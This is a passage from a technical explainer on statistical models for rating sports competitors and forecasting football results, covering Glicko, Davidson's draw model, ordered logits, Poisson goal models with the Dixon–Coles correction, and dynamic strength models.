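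Updating after every match weakens the effect of volatility further, because one result is seldom very surprising. In another skillratings test, a new player loses six games to another newcomer and then wins the seventh, and both end with a volatility of 0.060004. Volatility would respond more if it started higher, and many surprising rating periods in a row would add up. Still, it isn't surprising that Shelopugin and Sirotkin found that volatility changed the loss only marginally across about 1.2 million football matches.

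### TrueSkill and refitting old results

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox, also keeps a mean and an uncertainty for each player. According to Tang and colleagues, the main mathematical difference is that TrueSkill uses the normal curve where Glicko uses the logistic one. TrueSkill can also estimate individuals' skills from team results, which is useful in online games but not when the competitor is a football club. Tang and colleagues found that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill behaved similarly in almost all their experiments.

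All three systems process results in order and never revisit them. If a club loses to an unknown opponent who then beats everyone else, the loss becomes much weaker evidence against the club, but Glicko doesn't restore the club's lost points. Coulom (2008) addressed this with Whole-History Rating, which estimates every player's strength over time from all the games together. It predicted better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill in his experiments, and adding a game took less than a thousandth of a second. So Glicko loses at least some accuracy because of its shortcuts rather than because it tracks uncertainty.

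### When uncertainty should matter

Newcomers should benefit most from tracking uncertainty. Suppose a club joins a league with an RD of 250, the value that Shelopugin and Sirotkin give to clubs without a recent record, and its rating is some way off its true strength. The table shows its progress through fairly even matches against opponents with precise ratings, assuming for simplicity that no club's strength changes and that ratings change after each match.

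| Matches played | Glicko RD | Effective K in the latest match | Share of the initial error removed, Glicko | Share removed, Elo with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 237 | 34% | 3% |
| 5 | 132 | 100 | 72% | 14% |
| 10 | 101 | 58 | 84% | 25% |
| 20 | 74 | 32 | 91% | 44% |
| 38 | 55 | 17 | 95% | 67% |

These are averages, and luck still leaves Glicko's rating with a standard error of about 100 points after ten matches. But Elo has removed only a quarter of the initial error by then. A higher K would remove it faster but add noise to every established club's rating. Chess organisers have long used a rough version of Glicko's solution. FIDE, for example, gives new players a higher K than established ones.

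Absences work in much the same way. With c = 30 per month, a player with an RD of 50 who takes a year off returns with an RD of 115. The first even game back has an effective K of about 69, compared with 14 if the player had never been away. Tracking uncertainty is promising for national teams, since they play few matches at irregular intervals and their FIFA ratings have been slow to move away from their starting values.

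In an established league, by contrast, every club plays the same number of matches at nearly the same times, so the deviations settle at similar values. If strength changes by about c points per match, an even match removes as much variance as the drift adds when RD² is about 2sc. The effective K is then 2c for every club. Plain Glicko-2 with a volatility of 0.06, updated after each match, settles at an RD of about 60 and an effective K of about 21, so it in effect becomes Elo with a reasonable K. Its forecasts are also close to Elo's. For a 200-point gap between two such clubs, it gives an expected score of 0.752, compared with 0.760 for Elo.

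The summer break is an exception, because squads change while nobody plays. Between seasons, Shelopugin and Sirotkin add 16 points to the deviation of first-division clubs and 34 points to that of second-division clubs. Without this increase, the log loss of their forecasts was 0.0013 higher. That is a real gain on a sample of their size, but removing home advantage raised the log loss by 0.0097, more than seven times as much.

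The rating deviation (RD) also depends only on how much and how recently a team has played. If a club sells its best striker, the sale does not change its RD unless somebody increases it by hand.

### Glicko-2 in the Premier League

Nguyen and Tran tested what Glicko-2 gains from football-specific additions. They used 3,040 matches from eight Premier League seasons, 2008/09 to 2015/16, and kept three of those seasons (1,140 matches) for the final test. Their baseline was plain Glicko-2, with an ordered-logit step that turned rating differences into win, draw and loss probabilities.

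Four additions to Glicko-2 were tested, first separately and then together to find the best combination. The home bonus is either the same for the whole league or different for each team. The margin-of-victory adjustment replaces the plain result with a score that depends on the goal difference and how surprising it was. Structural shocks change the rating, deviation and volatility at the start of a season or after a transfer window. Dominance weighting uses statistics from the finished match, such as shots, to enlarge the update after a convincing win and shrink it after a lucky one.

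The table gives three scores, and lower is better for each. The Brier score is based on squared errors. The ranked probability score (RPS) also accounts for the order of the results (win, draw, loss). The log loss here covers all three results.

| Forecast | "Brier score" | RPS | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Glicko-2 | 0.1654 | 0.2060 | 0.9985 |
| With league-wide home advantage | 0.1611 | 0.2060 | 0.9985 |
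| With margin of victory | 0.1642 | 0.2060 | 0.9989 |
| With team home advantage (random walk) | 0.1644 | 0.2059 | 0.9982 |
| With structural shocks | 0.1648 | 0.2059 | 0.9980 |
| With team home advantage (Bayesian) | 0.1652 | 0.2060 | 0.9984 |
| With a "FIFA prior" on team strength | 0.1652 | 0.2058 | 0.9977 |
| With recent form | 0.1654 | 0.2060 | 0.9983 |
| With dominance weighting | – | 0.2056 | 0.9971 |
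| Best combination | 0.1587 | 0.2041 | 0.9928 |
| Betting odds | 0.1543 | 0.1996 | 0.9795 |

In the paper's main result, the best combination improved the Brier score by 4.04%. But the reported score can't be the Brier score that the paper defines, which sums the squared errors of all three probabilities. A forecaster who always gave each result a probability of one third would score 0.667 on that measure, and Shelopugin and Sirotkin's model, which had almost the same RPS as the best combination here, scored 0.597. Dividing the sum by three doesn't explain the reported score either, since that would give about 0.20.

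The numbers do fit the squared error of the expected score. If the expected score comes from the same three probabilities, then for every match

(S − E)² = 1.5 × RPS − 0.25 × three-outcome Brier score

The best combination's 0.1587 and RPS of 0.2041 then imply a three-outcome Brier score of 0.590, and the figures for the betting odds imply 0.580. Both are normal values for football, as is the 0.592 for plain Glicko-2 with home advantage. For plain Glicko-2 without home advantage, the equation gives 0.575, which is better than the odds and makes no sense for a forecast with a clearly worse RPS. This is probably because its expected score leaves out home advantage, while its win, draw and loss probabilities include it.

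That would also explain why adding league-wide home advantage improved the "Brier score" by 2.58% but left the RPS and log loss unchanged to six decimal places. The ordered-logit step fits two cut-off points to home wins, draws and away wins, which already accounts for an average home advantage. So well over half of the 4.04% corresponds to a correction that the three-way forecasts already included. On those forecasts, the best combination improved the RPS by 1.0% and the log loss by 0.6%.

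The best combination closed 61% of the gap between plain Glicko-2 and the betting odds on the expected score, and about 30% on RPS and log loss. It still trailed the odds by 2.82% on the expected score, 2.23% on RPS and 1.35% on log loss. Nguyen and Tran attribute these differences to information that bookmakers have and the ratings lack, such as injuries and line-ups.

Dominance weighting was the best single addition for three-way forecasts, but the evidence for it is thin. The result it gave the highest probability occurred in 598 of the 1,140 matches, against 596 for plain Glicko-2, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Stacking, which combines forecasts through a second model, improved the expected score by 3.7% without betting data but made the RPS 6% worse, so relying on the expected score alone is risky.

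Nguyen and Tran also simulated the second half of each test season many times, starting after round 19. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 5.5 points for clubs' points totals and 2.1 places for their final positions, and they identified 11 of the 12 top-four clubs. The table at the halfway point is already a good guide to the final one, so these results are hard to judge without a simple comparison, such as assuming that each club would repeat its first-half points total.

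The study's main limitation as a test of tracking uncertainty is that every rating model in it already has deviations and volatilities, and it doesn't include Elo. Only structural shocks adjust the uncertainty directly. They improved the expected score by 0.33%, but they also change the ratings. The study also doesn't test a count-based model, so its margin-of-victory result measures how much goal difference added to one rating system but doesn't compare that system with a model of goals.

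## How does a rating difference become probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss?

Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can give the same expected score. An expected score of 0.6 fits a side that wins 60% of its matches and loses 40%, one that wins 50%, draws 20% and loses 30%, or one that wins 20% and draws 80%. If E is the expected score and D the probability of a draw, the side wins with probability E − D/2 and loses with probability 1 − E − D/2, so at E = 0.6, D can be anything from 0 to 0.8. The expected score doesn't determine the average number of league points either, since football gives three points for a win and one for a draw. The side with no draws would average 1.8 points a match, and the side with 80% draws would average 1.4.

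Elo's formula gives only the expected score, E, so a forecaster needs a second formula for how often matches with a given rating gap end in a draw.

### Davidson's draw term

The most convenient one comes from Davidson, who extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1970. Let d be the rating gap, including any home bonus, and let q = 10^(d/800). Without draws, the side wins with probability q/(q + 1/q), which is Elo's curve written differently. Davidson adds a third term, ν (nu), for the draw:

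win = q / (q + 1/q + ν)

draw = ν / (q + 1/q + ν)

loss = (1/q) / (q + 1/q + ν)

When ν = 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Two equal teams draw with probability ν/(2 + ν), and draws become rarer as the rating gap grows. Shelopugin and Sirotkin used this formula for the Elo system in their tests. They tried values of ν from 0.6 to 1.1 on matches before the 2021 season, and 0.8 fitted best, which gives equal teams a 28.6% chance of a draw.

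For a gap of 200 points on neutral ground, q is 1.778, 1/q is 0.562, and the three terms add up to 3.141. The stronger side has a 56.6% chance of winning, a 25.5% chance of drawing and a 17.9% chance of losing. Its expected score is 0.566 plus half of 0.255, or 0.694, whereas the plain Elo curve gives 0.760 for the same gap.

In Davidson's model, 0.760 is the favourite's chance of winning a match that isn't drawn, 56.6 / (56.6 + 17.9). About a quarter of the matches are draws, which count as 0.5 for each side and lower the favourite's average score from 0.760 to 0.694. Szczecinski shows that near an even match, draws flatten the expected-score curve by a factor of 1 + ν/2, here 1.4, so Davidson's model with a divisor of 400 behaves much like an Elo curve with a divisor of 560.

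A 200-point gap means a bigger difference in strength on the plain Elo scale than on Davidson's scale with a divisor of 400, so the right formula depends on how the ratings were calculated. If a system updates its ratings with the plain Elo curve, they settle so that a side rated 200 points higher averages a score of 0.76. To match this, the forecaster should reduce Davidson's divisor from 400 to about 286, which gives the favourite a 64.2% chance of winning, 23.0% of drawing and 12.8% of losing. Alternatively, the system can use Davidson's expected score in its updates, as Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) propose in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*. This is no harder to compute than Elo.

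The model has been criticized for treating draws as irrelevant to which of two players is stronger and by how much, because the odds of a win against a loss are q² whatever the value of ν. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) takes up this old doubt and argues that draws do matter. If one player has beaten another twice and lost once, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between them is 120 points. Adding 97 draws leaves the estimate at 120, although the players now look almost equal. This happens only if those 100 games also have to determine ν. Football forecasters can nearly always estimate ν from thousands of other matches. If those matches fix it at 0.8, the 97 draws pull the estimated gap down to about 5 points.

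### Two cut-points

The other common method imagines a hidden performance difference in each match, equal to the rating gap plus random luck. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) sets it out with a single threshold: a side wins if the difference in its favour exceeds the threshold, loses if the opponent's advantage does, and draws in between. If luck follows the logistic curve and the threshold is t rating points, then

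win = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − t)/400))

loss = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + t)/400))

and the draw takes what is left. This is an ordered logit. An ordered probit uses the normal curve instead. The two cut-points, −t and t, need not be symmetrical. Nguyen and Tran write them as two separate thresholds and apply them to a rating gap that can include a home bonus.

*Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (2026) uses an ordered probit on Elo differences because a loss, a draw and a win in football correspond to a negative, zero and positive goal difference, which gives them a natural order. But the Elo difference has the same coefficient at both cut-points, which restricts how the draw probability can change.

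The ordered logit's restriction affects its forecasts for uneven matches. With a threshold of 102 points, it gives equal teams a 28.6% chance of a draw, the same as Davidson's model with ν = 0.8. For an 800-point favourite, Davidson's model makes a draw eight times as likely as a defeat, whereas the ordered logit's ratio cannot exceed about 2.2, however large the rating gap. Few league matches are that uneven, though qualifiers between national teams can be.

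A multinomial logit removes the restriction by giving each result its own intercept and its own coefficient for the rating gap. The UEFA study fits one as a check on its ordered probit. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) uses one with nine coefficients as its baseline, and works through the example of Spain (rated 2123) against Morocco (1923) on neutral ground. The 200-point gap becomes a 61.4% chance of a Spain win, 22.9% of a draw and 15.7% of a Morocco win. Because of the extra freedom, the formula doesn't guarantee the same forecast if Morocco is listed first. Davidson's model, the special case in which the draw's coefficient lies exactly halfway between the other two, guarantees the same forecast in either order.

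### The draw rate hidden in Elo

For decades, chess organisers have counted a draw as half a win without any model of how often draws happen. Szczecinski and Djebbi worked out which model would justify the practice.

Write p for Elo's expected score. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, so does the square of their sum:

p² + 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1

Let these three terms be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The expected score is then p² + p(1 − p), which equals p, as it should. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a result with score S is

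2S ln p + 2(1 − S) ln(1 − p)

This is exactly twice the log-likelihood for a contest without draws, except that S can now also be 0.5. Its gradient is therefore proportional to S − p, so a gradient step gives the ordinary Elo update, with the factor of 2 absorbed into the K-factor. For this model, counting a draw as half a win is exact maximum likelihood estimation, done one gradient step at a time.

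One method models each match as two independent games, each of which a side wins with probability p, its Elo expected score. The match is a draw if each side wins one game. Two equal sides would therefore draw half their matches and win a quarter each. This is equivalent to Davidson's model with ν = 2 and a rating divisor half of Elo's.

Szczecinski's later paper proves that no other model matches Elo's update, and extends the result to contests with more than three outcomes. The update matches a probability model only if the scores are equally spaced, for example 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the six possible set scores in volleyball. If an organiser counted a draw as a third of a win, as football's league tables do, the ratings would still move sensibly, but the update would not match any model of win, draw and loss probabilities.

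None of this was part of the design. *FIFA ranking* (2022) identifies the same Davidson model behind FIFA's formula, but calls this reading "reverse-engineered" because FIFA's own document mentions nothing like it. According to Szczecinski and Djebbi, Glickman's original Glicko paper also lacked a consistent set of probabilities for the three results. It gave a win probability of p, a loss probability of 1 − p and a draw probability of √(p(1 − p)), which add up to 1.5 instead of 1 for equal players.

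The table compares the formulas for a 200-point favourite on neutral ground.

| Formula | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Draws between equal teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model implicit in Elo | 57.7% | 36.5% | 5.8% | 0.760 | 50% |
| Davidson, ν = 0.8, divisor 400 | 56.6% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 0.694 | 28.6% |
| Davidson, ν = 0.8, divisor 286 | 64.2% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 0.757 | 28.6% |
| Ordered logit, cut-points at ±102 | 63.7% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 0.744 | 28.6% |
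| World Cup multinomial logit | 61.4% | 22.9% | 15.7% | 0.729 | – |

### One model for rating, another for prediction

Elo implies that 50% of matches between equal teams end in draws, but only about 25% of Premier League matches did over the ten seasons that Szczecinski and Djebbi examined. This error harms Elo's forecasts far more than its ratings, so it isn't by itself a reason to stop using Elo.

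Szczecinski reused the 30 simulated players, this time with results that followed a Davidson model with ν = 0.67 and a home advantage. He rated them with plain Elo at K = 20, ignoring home advantage, and then tried several ways of turning the ratings into forecasts:

| Ratings | Forecasting formula | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Model implicit in Elo | 1.118 |
| Elo | Draw rate and scale from observed frequencies | 0.999 |
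| Elo | The same, with home advantage | 0.990 |
| Elo | Draw rate, scale and home advantage fitted together | 0.987 |
| Updated with the true model | True model, with the scale refitted | 0.984 |
| True strengths | True model | 0.976 |

The implicit model did worse than giving every result a probability of one third regardless of the players, which has a log loss of 1.099. Correcting the draw rate and the scale removed most of the excess log loss. Replacing Elo's update with one based on the true model reduced it by only another 0.003.

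Szczecinski and Djebbi had found much the same in real matches. They started each Premier League season with all ratings equal and scored the forecasts for its second half. The log loss averaged 0.98 over the ten seasons, whether they used ν = 1 in both the update and the forecast or kept plain Elo ratings and used ν = 1 only in the forecast. Using ν = 0.7 in both gave 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the betting odds.

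They nevertheless recommended ν = 1 as a cautious choice. Any smaller value makes a draw between equal teams less likely than a win for either, and they found it counterintuitive that a slightly stronger side should be more likely to lose than to draw. That doesn't seem a good reason to distrust the data, because a draw requires both sides to score the same number of goals, and there is no reason this should happen in a third of even matches.

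A forecaster can keep the Elo ratings and fit ν, the scale and the home advantage together to past matches. A quick estimate of ν is 2D/(1 − D), where D is the overall share of draws. This gives 0.67 when 25% of matches are draws, but the estimate is too low when many matches are uneven, because uneven matches produce fewer draws. In Szczecinski's FIFA data, a frequency-based estimate was 0.56, which implies that equal national teams draw 22% of their matches. Fitting all three parameters together gave 0.74, which implies 27%.

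When equal players draw more than half their games, Elo's curve becomes a poor approximation to the expected score in Davidson's model, whatever the scale. Using Elo without modification is therefore riskier where most games are drawn.

### Draws between strong players

In correspondence chess, players may take days or weeks over a move and consult chess engines. About 95% of games between the highest-rated players end in draws, but much weaker players draw far less often. Davidson's model can't represent this difference because it gives any two evenly matched players the same chance of a draw, whether they are beginners or grandmasters.

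Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets both the draw rate and the advantage of moving first depend on the average strength of the pair. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two strengths in units of 174 rating points, with zero at 1500, and let a be their average. If the first player has White, the three probabilities are proportional to

win: exp(θ₁ + (α₀ + α₁a)/4)

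loss: exp(θ₂ − (α₀ + α₁a)/4)

draw: exp(β₀ + (1 + β₁)a)

Dividing all three terms by exp(a) gives Davidson's model with ν = exp(β₀ + β₁a), so a positive β₁ makes draws more common as the players get stronger. White's bonus is (α₀ + α₁a)/2 in the same units, and a positive α₁ makes it grow with the players' strength too.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019 and estimated β₁ at 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. With no first-move advantage, the fitted model predicts that two players rated 1500 draw 23.8% of their games. For two players rated about 1850, the formula gives 28.4%, although the paper prints 48.9% because of an arithmetic error. White's bonus rises from about 32 to 38 points over the same range, but the evidence for that rise is thin because the interval for α₁ starts at 0.000. The full model fitted better than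 a version with a constant draw rate and a constant bonus, but this comparison used the same games that Glickman used to estimate the model.

The effect is much larger in correspondence chess. Glickman used the model to build a rating system for the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) and tuned it on 392,658 games. With the parameters that predicted best, two equally rated players had a 41.6% chance of a draw at 1500 and a 95.0% chance at 2500. Officials didn't want the resulting ratings, because many strong players would have passed 3000 and draws between top players would hardly have changed their ratings. The version in use since 2023 assumes 60% at 1500 and 80% at 2500. Those values are defensible for a ranking, but a forecaster working from these ratings should use the observed draw rates.

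In this model, strong players draw more often, so a draw is evidence that both players are strong, and two equal players could both gain rating points by drawing with each other. With the best-predicting parameters, the update would count a draw as 0.79 of a win. Glickman set this value back to one half.

This dependence on strength is almost absent in football. Shelopugin and Sirotkin fitted a version of the model that also accounted for each match's expected number of goals to leagues around the world, and the equivalent of β₁ averaged 0.009.

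### Draws and goals

In football, the chance of a draw depends on how much the teams score. Shelopugin and Sirotkin compare two matches between equal teams, assuming that each side's goals follow an independent Poisson distribution. The teams draw 29.1% of the time if each has 1.1 expected goals, and 23.4% of the time if each has 1.6. With more goals, the totals can differ in more ways, and the most common drawn scores become less likely. The chance of 0–0 falls from 11% to 4%.

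The rating gap and the difference in expected goals are both zero in each match. Davidson's model needs ν = 0.82 for the first match and 0.61 for the second, but a forecaster who has only the two ratings cannot know which to use. A separate ν for each league helps if teams play more cautiously in some leagues than in others. Neither this nor Glickman's average strength helps within a league, where defensive and attacking clubs can have identical ratings. Shelopugin and Sirotkin address this by using expected goals from a separate model in their rating system's formulas for draws and home advantage. Removing that input raised their log loss by about 0.002.

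## How do goal models produce match probabilities?

Goal models start from the number of goals each side is likely to score, so they can distinguish a cautious match between equal sides from an open one.

### From strengths to expected goals

Most goal models follow Maher in giving each team one number for attack and one for defence. With μ₁ for the home side's expected goals and μ₂ for the visitors', Koopman and Lit (2017), in *Forecasting Football Match Results in National League Competitions*, write

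μ₁ = exp(home advantage + home attack − visitors' defence)

μ₂ = exp(visitors' attack − home defence)

Suppose Redhaven, with an attack of 0.24 and a defence of 0.10, play at home to Eastmere, with an attack of 0.20 and a defence of 0.07. If home advantage is 0.30, Redhaven's expected goals are exp(0.24 − 0.07 + 0.30), or 1.6, and Eastmere's are exp(0.20 − 0.10), or 1.1.

The exponential keeps both averages positive and makes each strength change expected goals by a percentage. A home advantage of 0.30 raises the home side's expected goals by 35%, whoever is playing, so it adds more goals for a side that already scores a lot. That is close to the 34% difference in Koopman and Lit's data for the Premier League from 2009 to 2016, where home teams averaged 1.57 goals and visitors 1.17.

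If goals follow independent Poisson distributions and these strengths are estimated by maximum likelihood, each team's expected goals over the fitted matches add up to the goals it actually scored. The same is true of goals conceded. An attack strength is therefore a team's goal total, adjusted for the venue and the defences it faced.

A model of a 20-team league has 40 strengths, one for each team's attack and one for its defence. One of the 40 is redundant, because adding the same amount to every attack and every defence doesn't change any forecast. Koopman and Lit remove the redundancy by making the attack strengths add up to zero. Ridall, Titman and Pettitt, in *Bayesian state-space models for the modelling and prediction of the results*, initially measure every defence relative to Arsenal's.

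### The score matrix

If a side averages μ goals, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it scores exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The Poisson distribution describes a side that has the same small chance of scoring at every moment of the match, whatever has happened so far. Redhaven then score no goals 20.2% of the time, one goal 32.3% and two goals 25.8%. Eastmere score no goals 33.3% of the time and one goal 36.6%.

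If neither side's goals affect the other's, the probability of a score is the product of the two sides' probabilities. A 2–1 home win has a probability of 25.8% × 36.6%, or 9.5%. The score matrix does this for every score (in %):

| Redhaven's goals | Eastmere 0 | Eastmere 1 | Eastmere 2 | Eastmere 3 | Eastmere 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
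| 2 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4+ | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Redhaven's wins lie below the diagonal and add up to 49.0%. The draws, on the diagonal, add up to 24.9%, and Eastmere's wins to 26.2%. (The last cell contains all three results, so a computer needs a longer table. Shelopugin and Sirotkin stop at 14 goals for each side, and Koopman and Lit at 25.)

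The matrix works the same way wherever the two averages come from. Shelopugin and Sirotkin predict each side's goals with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, instead of estimating attack and defence strengths. Their model uses 52 features, such as recent goals, the league and days since the last match.

A forecaster who needs only the goal difference can skip the matrix. The difference between two independent Poisson counts follows the Skellam distribution, in which a margin of k goals has probability

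P(k) = e^(−(μ₁ + μ₂)) × (μ₁/μ₂)^(k/2) × I(2√(μ₁μ₂))

Here I is the modified Bessel function of order |k|. This looks forbidding, but for a draw it is only a short sum:

1 + 1.76 + 1.76²/4 + 1.76³/36 + … = 3.704

where 1.76 is μ₁ × μ₂. Multiplying by e^(−2.7), or 0.0672, gives 24.9% again, and the terms of the sum correspond to 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and so on.

The Skellam distribution also shows how much luck there is in a football match. Redhaven's expected margin is μ₁ − μ₂, or 0.5 goals, but its standard deviation is √(μ₁ + μ₂), or 1.6 goals.

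A model fitted only to goal differences treats 1–0 and 3–2 as the same result, so it has less information to separate attack from defence. But it needs weaker assumptions, because any goals added equally to both sides cancel out and the difference still follows a Skellam distribution.

### The Dixon–Coles correction

Models that treat the two teams' goals as independent Poisson variables often predict too few draws. In *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2026) fitted such a model to five seasons of the German, English and Spanish top divisions and simulated the number of draws. In some of those seasons, the real number was clearly higher.

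Dixon and Coles repaired this by changing only the four lowest scores. A parameter ρ (rho) sets the size of the change, and each probability gets its own multiplier. With Shelopugin and Sirotkin's estimate of ρ = −0.060, the correction to Redhaven's match is:

| Score | Multiplier | Value here | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − μ₁μ₂ρ | 1.106 | 6.72% | 7.43% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μ₂ρ | 0.934 | 10.75% | 10.04% |
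| 0–1 | 1 + μ₁ρ | 0.904 | 7.39% | 6.68% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 1.060 | 11.83% | 12.54% |

The forecast becomes 48.2% for a home win, 26.3% for a draw and 25.4% for an away win.

The multipliers are designed to change all four probabilities by the same amount, here 0.71 percentage points. Redhaven's chance of failing to score stays the same because 0–0 gains exactly what 0–1 loses. Their chance of scoring once is also unchanged, as are Eastmere's chances of scoring zero or one. The correction therefore changes how the two sides' goals combine without changing either side's expected goals.

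The correction is still ad hoc, because nothing in the model explains why 1–1 should be too rare and 2–2 just right. It also has less effect when many goals are expected, since low scores are then unlikely. With expected goals of 2.5 and 2.0, the same ρ would add only 0.7 percentage points to the draw probability, compared with 1.4 here.

### Are the two sides' goals related?

The bivariate Poisson model adds a third Poisson count to both teams' scores. Maher used it for football in 1982, and Karlis and Ntzoufras developed it further in 2003. If Redhaven's 1.6 expected goals consist of 1.5 of their own and 0.1 shared, and Eastmere's 1.1 consist of 1.0 of their own and the same 0.1, the two scores have a covariance of 0.1 and a correlation of about 0.08. The shared goals cancel out of the difference between the scores, so the result depends only on the 1.5 and the 1.0. This gives the same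 forecast as for Redhaven's match against Milbrook, with a 26.0% chance of a draw.

This model can represent only a positive correlation between home and away goals. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues reject it for their data because the correlation was negative in most of the leagues and seasons they examined.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a raw correlation also reflects differences in team strength. Suppose the home and away sides have expected goals of 2.2 and 0.8 in half of a league's matches, and 1.0 and 1.4 in the other half. Even if their goals are independent within every match, the correlation across the league is −0.12, because strong home sides tend to score more and concede less. Subtracting each side's expected goals first makes the test fair. Ridall and colleagues did this for the Premier League, divided the remainders by their standard deviations, and found an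 average correlation of about +0.05. It was positive in almost every season, with 2019/20 as the main exception. The two sides' goals therefore seem to be weakly related.

Differences in team strength also distort checks of whether goals follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance should equal its mean. In the invented league, home goals have a variance 1.22 times their mean, although the goals in each match follow a Poisson distribution exactly. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues report variance-to-mean ratios above 1.2 in the Bundesliga and treat them as a reason to consider the negative binomial distribution, which allows a larger variance. But differences in strength alone could produce ratios that large. Koopman and Lit tried a bivariate negative binomial model and found that it did not improve their forecasts.

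Ridall and colleagues looked for excess variation in scores after allowing for team strength. They counted about five scores per season that were more than three standard deviations above expectation, and compared this with the two that a normal distribution would produce. But the normal distribution is the wrong benchmark because Poisson counts have a longer upper tail. If all 380 matches in a season had expected goals of 1.6 and 1.1, independent Poisson distributions would produce about four such scores.

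Their own model multiplies both sides' expected goals by a shared random factor, so some matches are open and others tight. This allows for both extra variance and a positive correlation between the scores. Their fitted values imply a standard deviation of about 0.39 for the factor, which would raise the chance of a draw between Redhaven and Eastmere to 27.1% and give the two scores a correlation of 0.17. That correlation is more than three times what they found in the residuals and may be too high, since the model forecast about 2% more draws than occurred in the seasons used for fitting and 8% more in the later test seasons.

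### Scoring rates that depend on the score

Poisson models also assume that a side plays the same way at 0–0 as at 2–0. *A Birth Process Model for Association Football Matches* (Dixon and Robinson, 1998) drops this assumption. In a birth process, each goal moves the match to a new state with its own scoring rates. The model uses the times of goals to estimate the teams' strengths together with the effect of the current score.

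Shelopugin and Sirotkin built a simpler version from their expected goals. They estimated that a side leading by one goal scores at 80% of its normal rate, while a side trailing by one scores at about 120%. At 0–0, the teams' rates suggest that Redhaven have a 59% chance of scoring the next goal, if there is one. Once Redhaven lead 1–0, their rate falls from 1.6 to about 1.28 goals per match and Eastmere's rises from 1.1 to about 1.33, so Eastmere become slightly more likely to score next. This makes equalisers more common, which offers a reason for the extra draws that the Dixon–Coles correction doesn't provide.

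At a three-goal lead the pattern reverses. The leading side scores 23% more than its normal rate and the trailing side 14.5% less. Shelopugin and Sirotkin point out that a change of tactics may not be the cause, because matches that reach 3–0 are unusual. For example, the trailing side may have had a player sent off, which helped cause the lead and affects scoring for the rest of the match.

These percentages are rough because Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated nine parameters from final results alone, and very different combinations of values gave almost the same probabilities of a win, draw and loss. Goal times would show directly how long each score lasted and how many goals followed. They also rescaled the rates so that each side's expected goals stayed the same and only the distribution of scores changed.

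### Letting attack and defence change

The simplest way to track changes in team strength is to refit the model regularly and give old matches less weight. Dixon and Coles multiply each match's contribution to the log-likelihood by exp(−ξt), where t is the age of the match and ξ (xi) sets the rate of decay.

Forecasters usually choose ξ by trying several values and keeping the one that forecasts best. They can't choose it by maximising the weighted likelihood, because a log-likelihood for scores is negative and giving every match a weight near zero would increase it. Ridall and colleagues tested values on Premier League seasons from 1996/97 to 2009/10 and found a half-life of 380 days. A match from a year ago then counts for 51% of a match today, and one from two years ago for 26%. With 38 matches a season, the weights for an established club add up to about 57 full matches.

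Each refit uses all the matches again, so a result between two clubs can change the estimate of a third. Ridall and colleagues contrast this with sequential methods, which update only the two clubs that played. Refitting isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since Coulom's Whole-History Rating predicted better than Elo and Glicko by reconsidering old results. A more serious weakness is that the weighted model still estimates one fixed strength per team for the whole period, so after a sudden change its estimate mixes the team's old and new strengths.

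State-space models instead treat attack and defence as hidden strengths that move a little at random between matches. Because nobody observes these strengths, the likelihood has to average over every path they could have taken. Crowder, Dixon and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic modelling and prediction of English football league matches for betting*, fitted such a model to the 92 English league clubs from 1992 to 1997, using approximations because the exact calculation took too much computation. Koopman and Lit (2012; journal version 2015), in *A Dynamic Bivariate Poisson Model for Analysing and Forecasting Match Results*, later used simulation to fit one to the Premier League.

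Ridall and colleagues avoid the simulation by describing each strength with a gamma distribution, which has parameters p and q and a mean of p/q. Very roughly, p counts the goals seen so far and q counts the goals an average attack would have scored in the same matches. Before each round, the model multiplies both by about 0.987, which keeps the mean the same but increases the uncertainty. After the match, it adds the actual goals to p and the average attack's expected goals to q.

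Suppose Redhaven's attack has p = 54 and q = 50, so its mean is 1.08 on this multiplicative scale. After the discount, p is 53.3 and q is 49.35. Redhaven then score three goals against Eastmere, where an average attack would be expected to score 1.48. This raises p to 56.3 and q to 50.83, so the attack's mean rises to 1.11. The change equals Redhaven's actual goals minus their own expected goals (3 − 1.6), divided by the new q. The mean therefore moves more for a club with little evidence behind its strength than for an established one, as in Glicko. The fitted models discard 20–26% of the accumulated evidence between seasons, compared with 1–2% between rounds.

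Macrì-Demartino and colleagues let carry-over differ by club, by half-season, and between attack and defence. Their model stays close to a club's old strength when new results match it, and relies mostly on the new results when they conflict. This is a sensible way to handle a new manager or a busy transfer window, but the gains so far are small. In the second half of the 2024/25 Premier League season, the model's best Brier score was 0.576, compared with 0.578 or 0.579 for three less flexible methods. Half a season has only about 190 matches, too few to tell whether a difference that small is real.

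### Updating by the gradient

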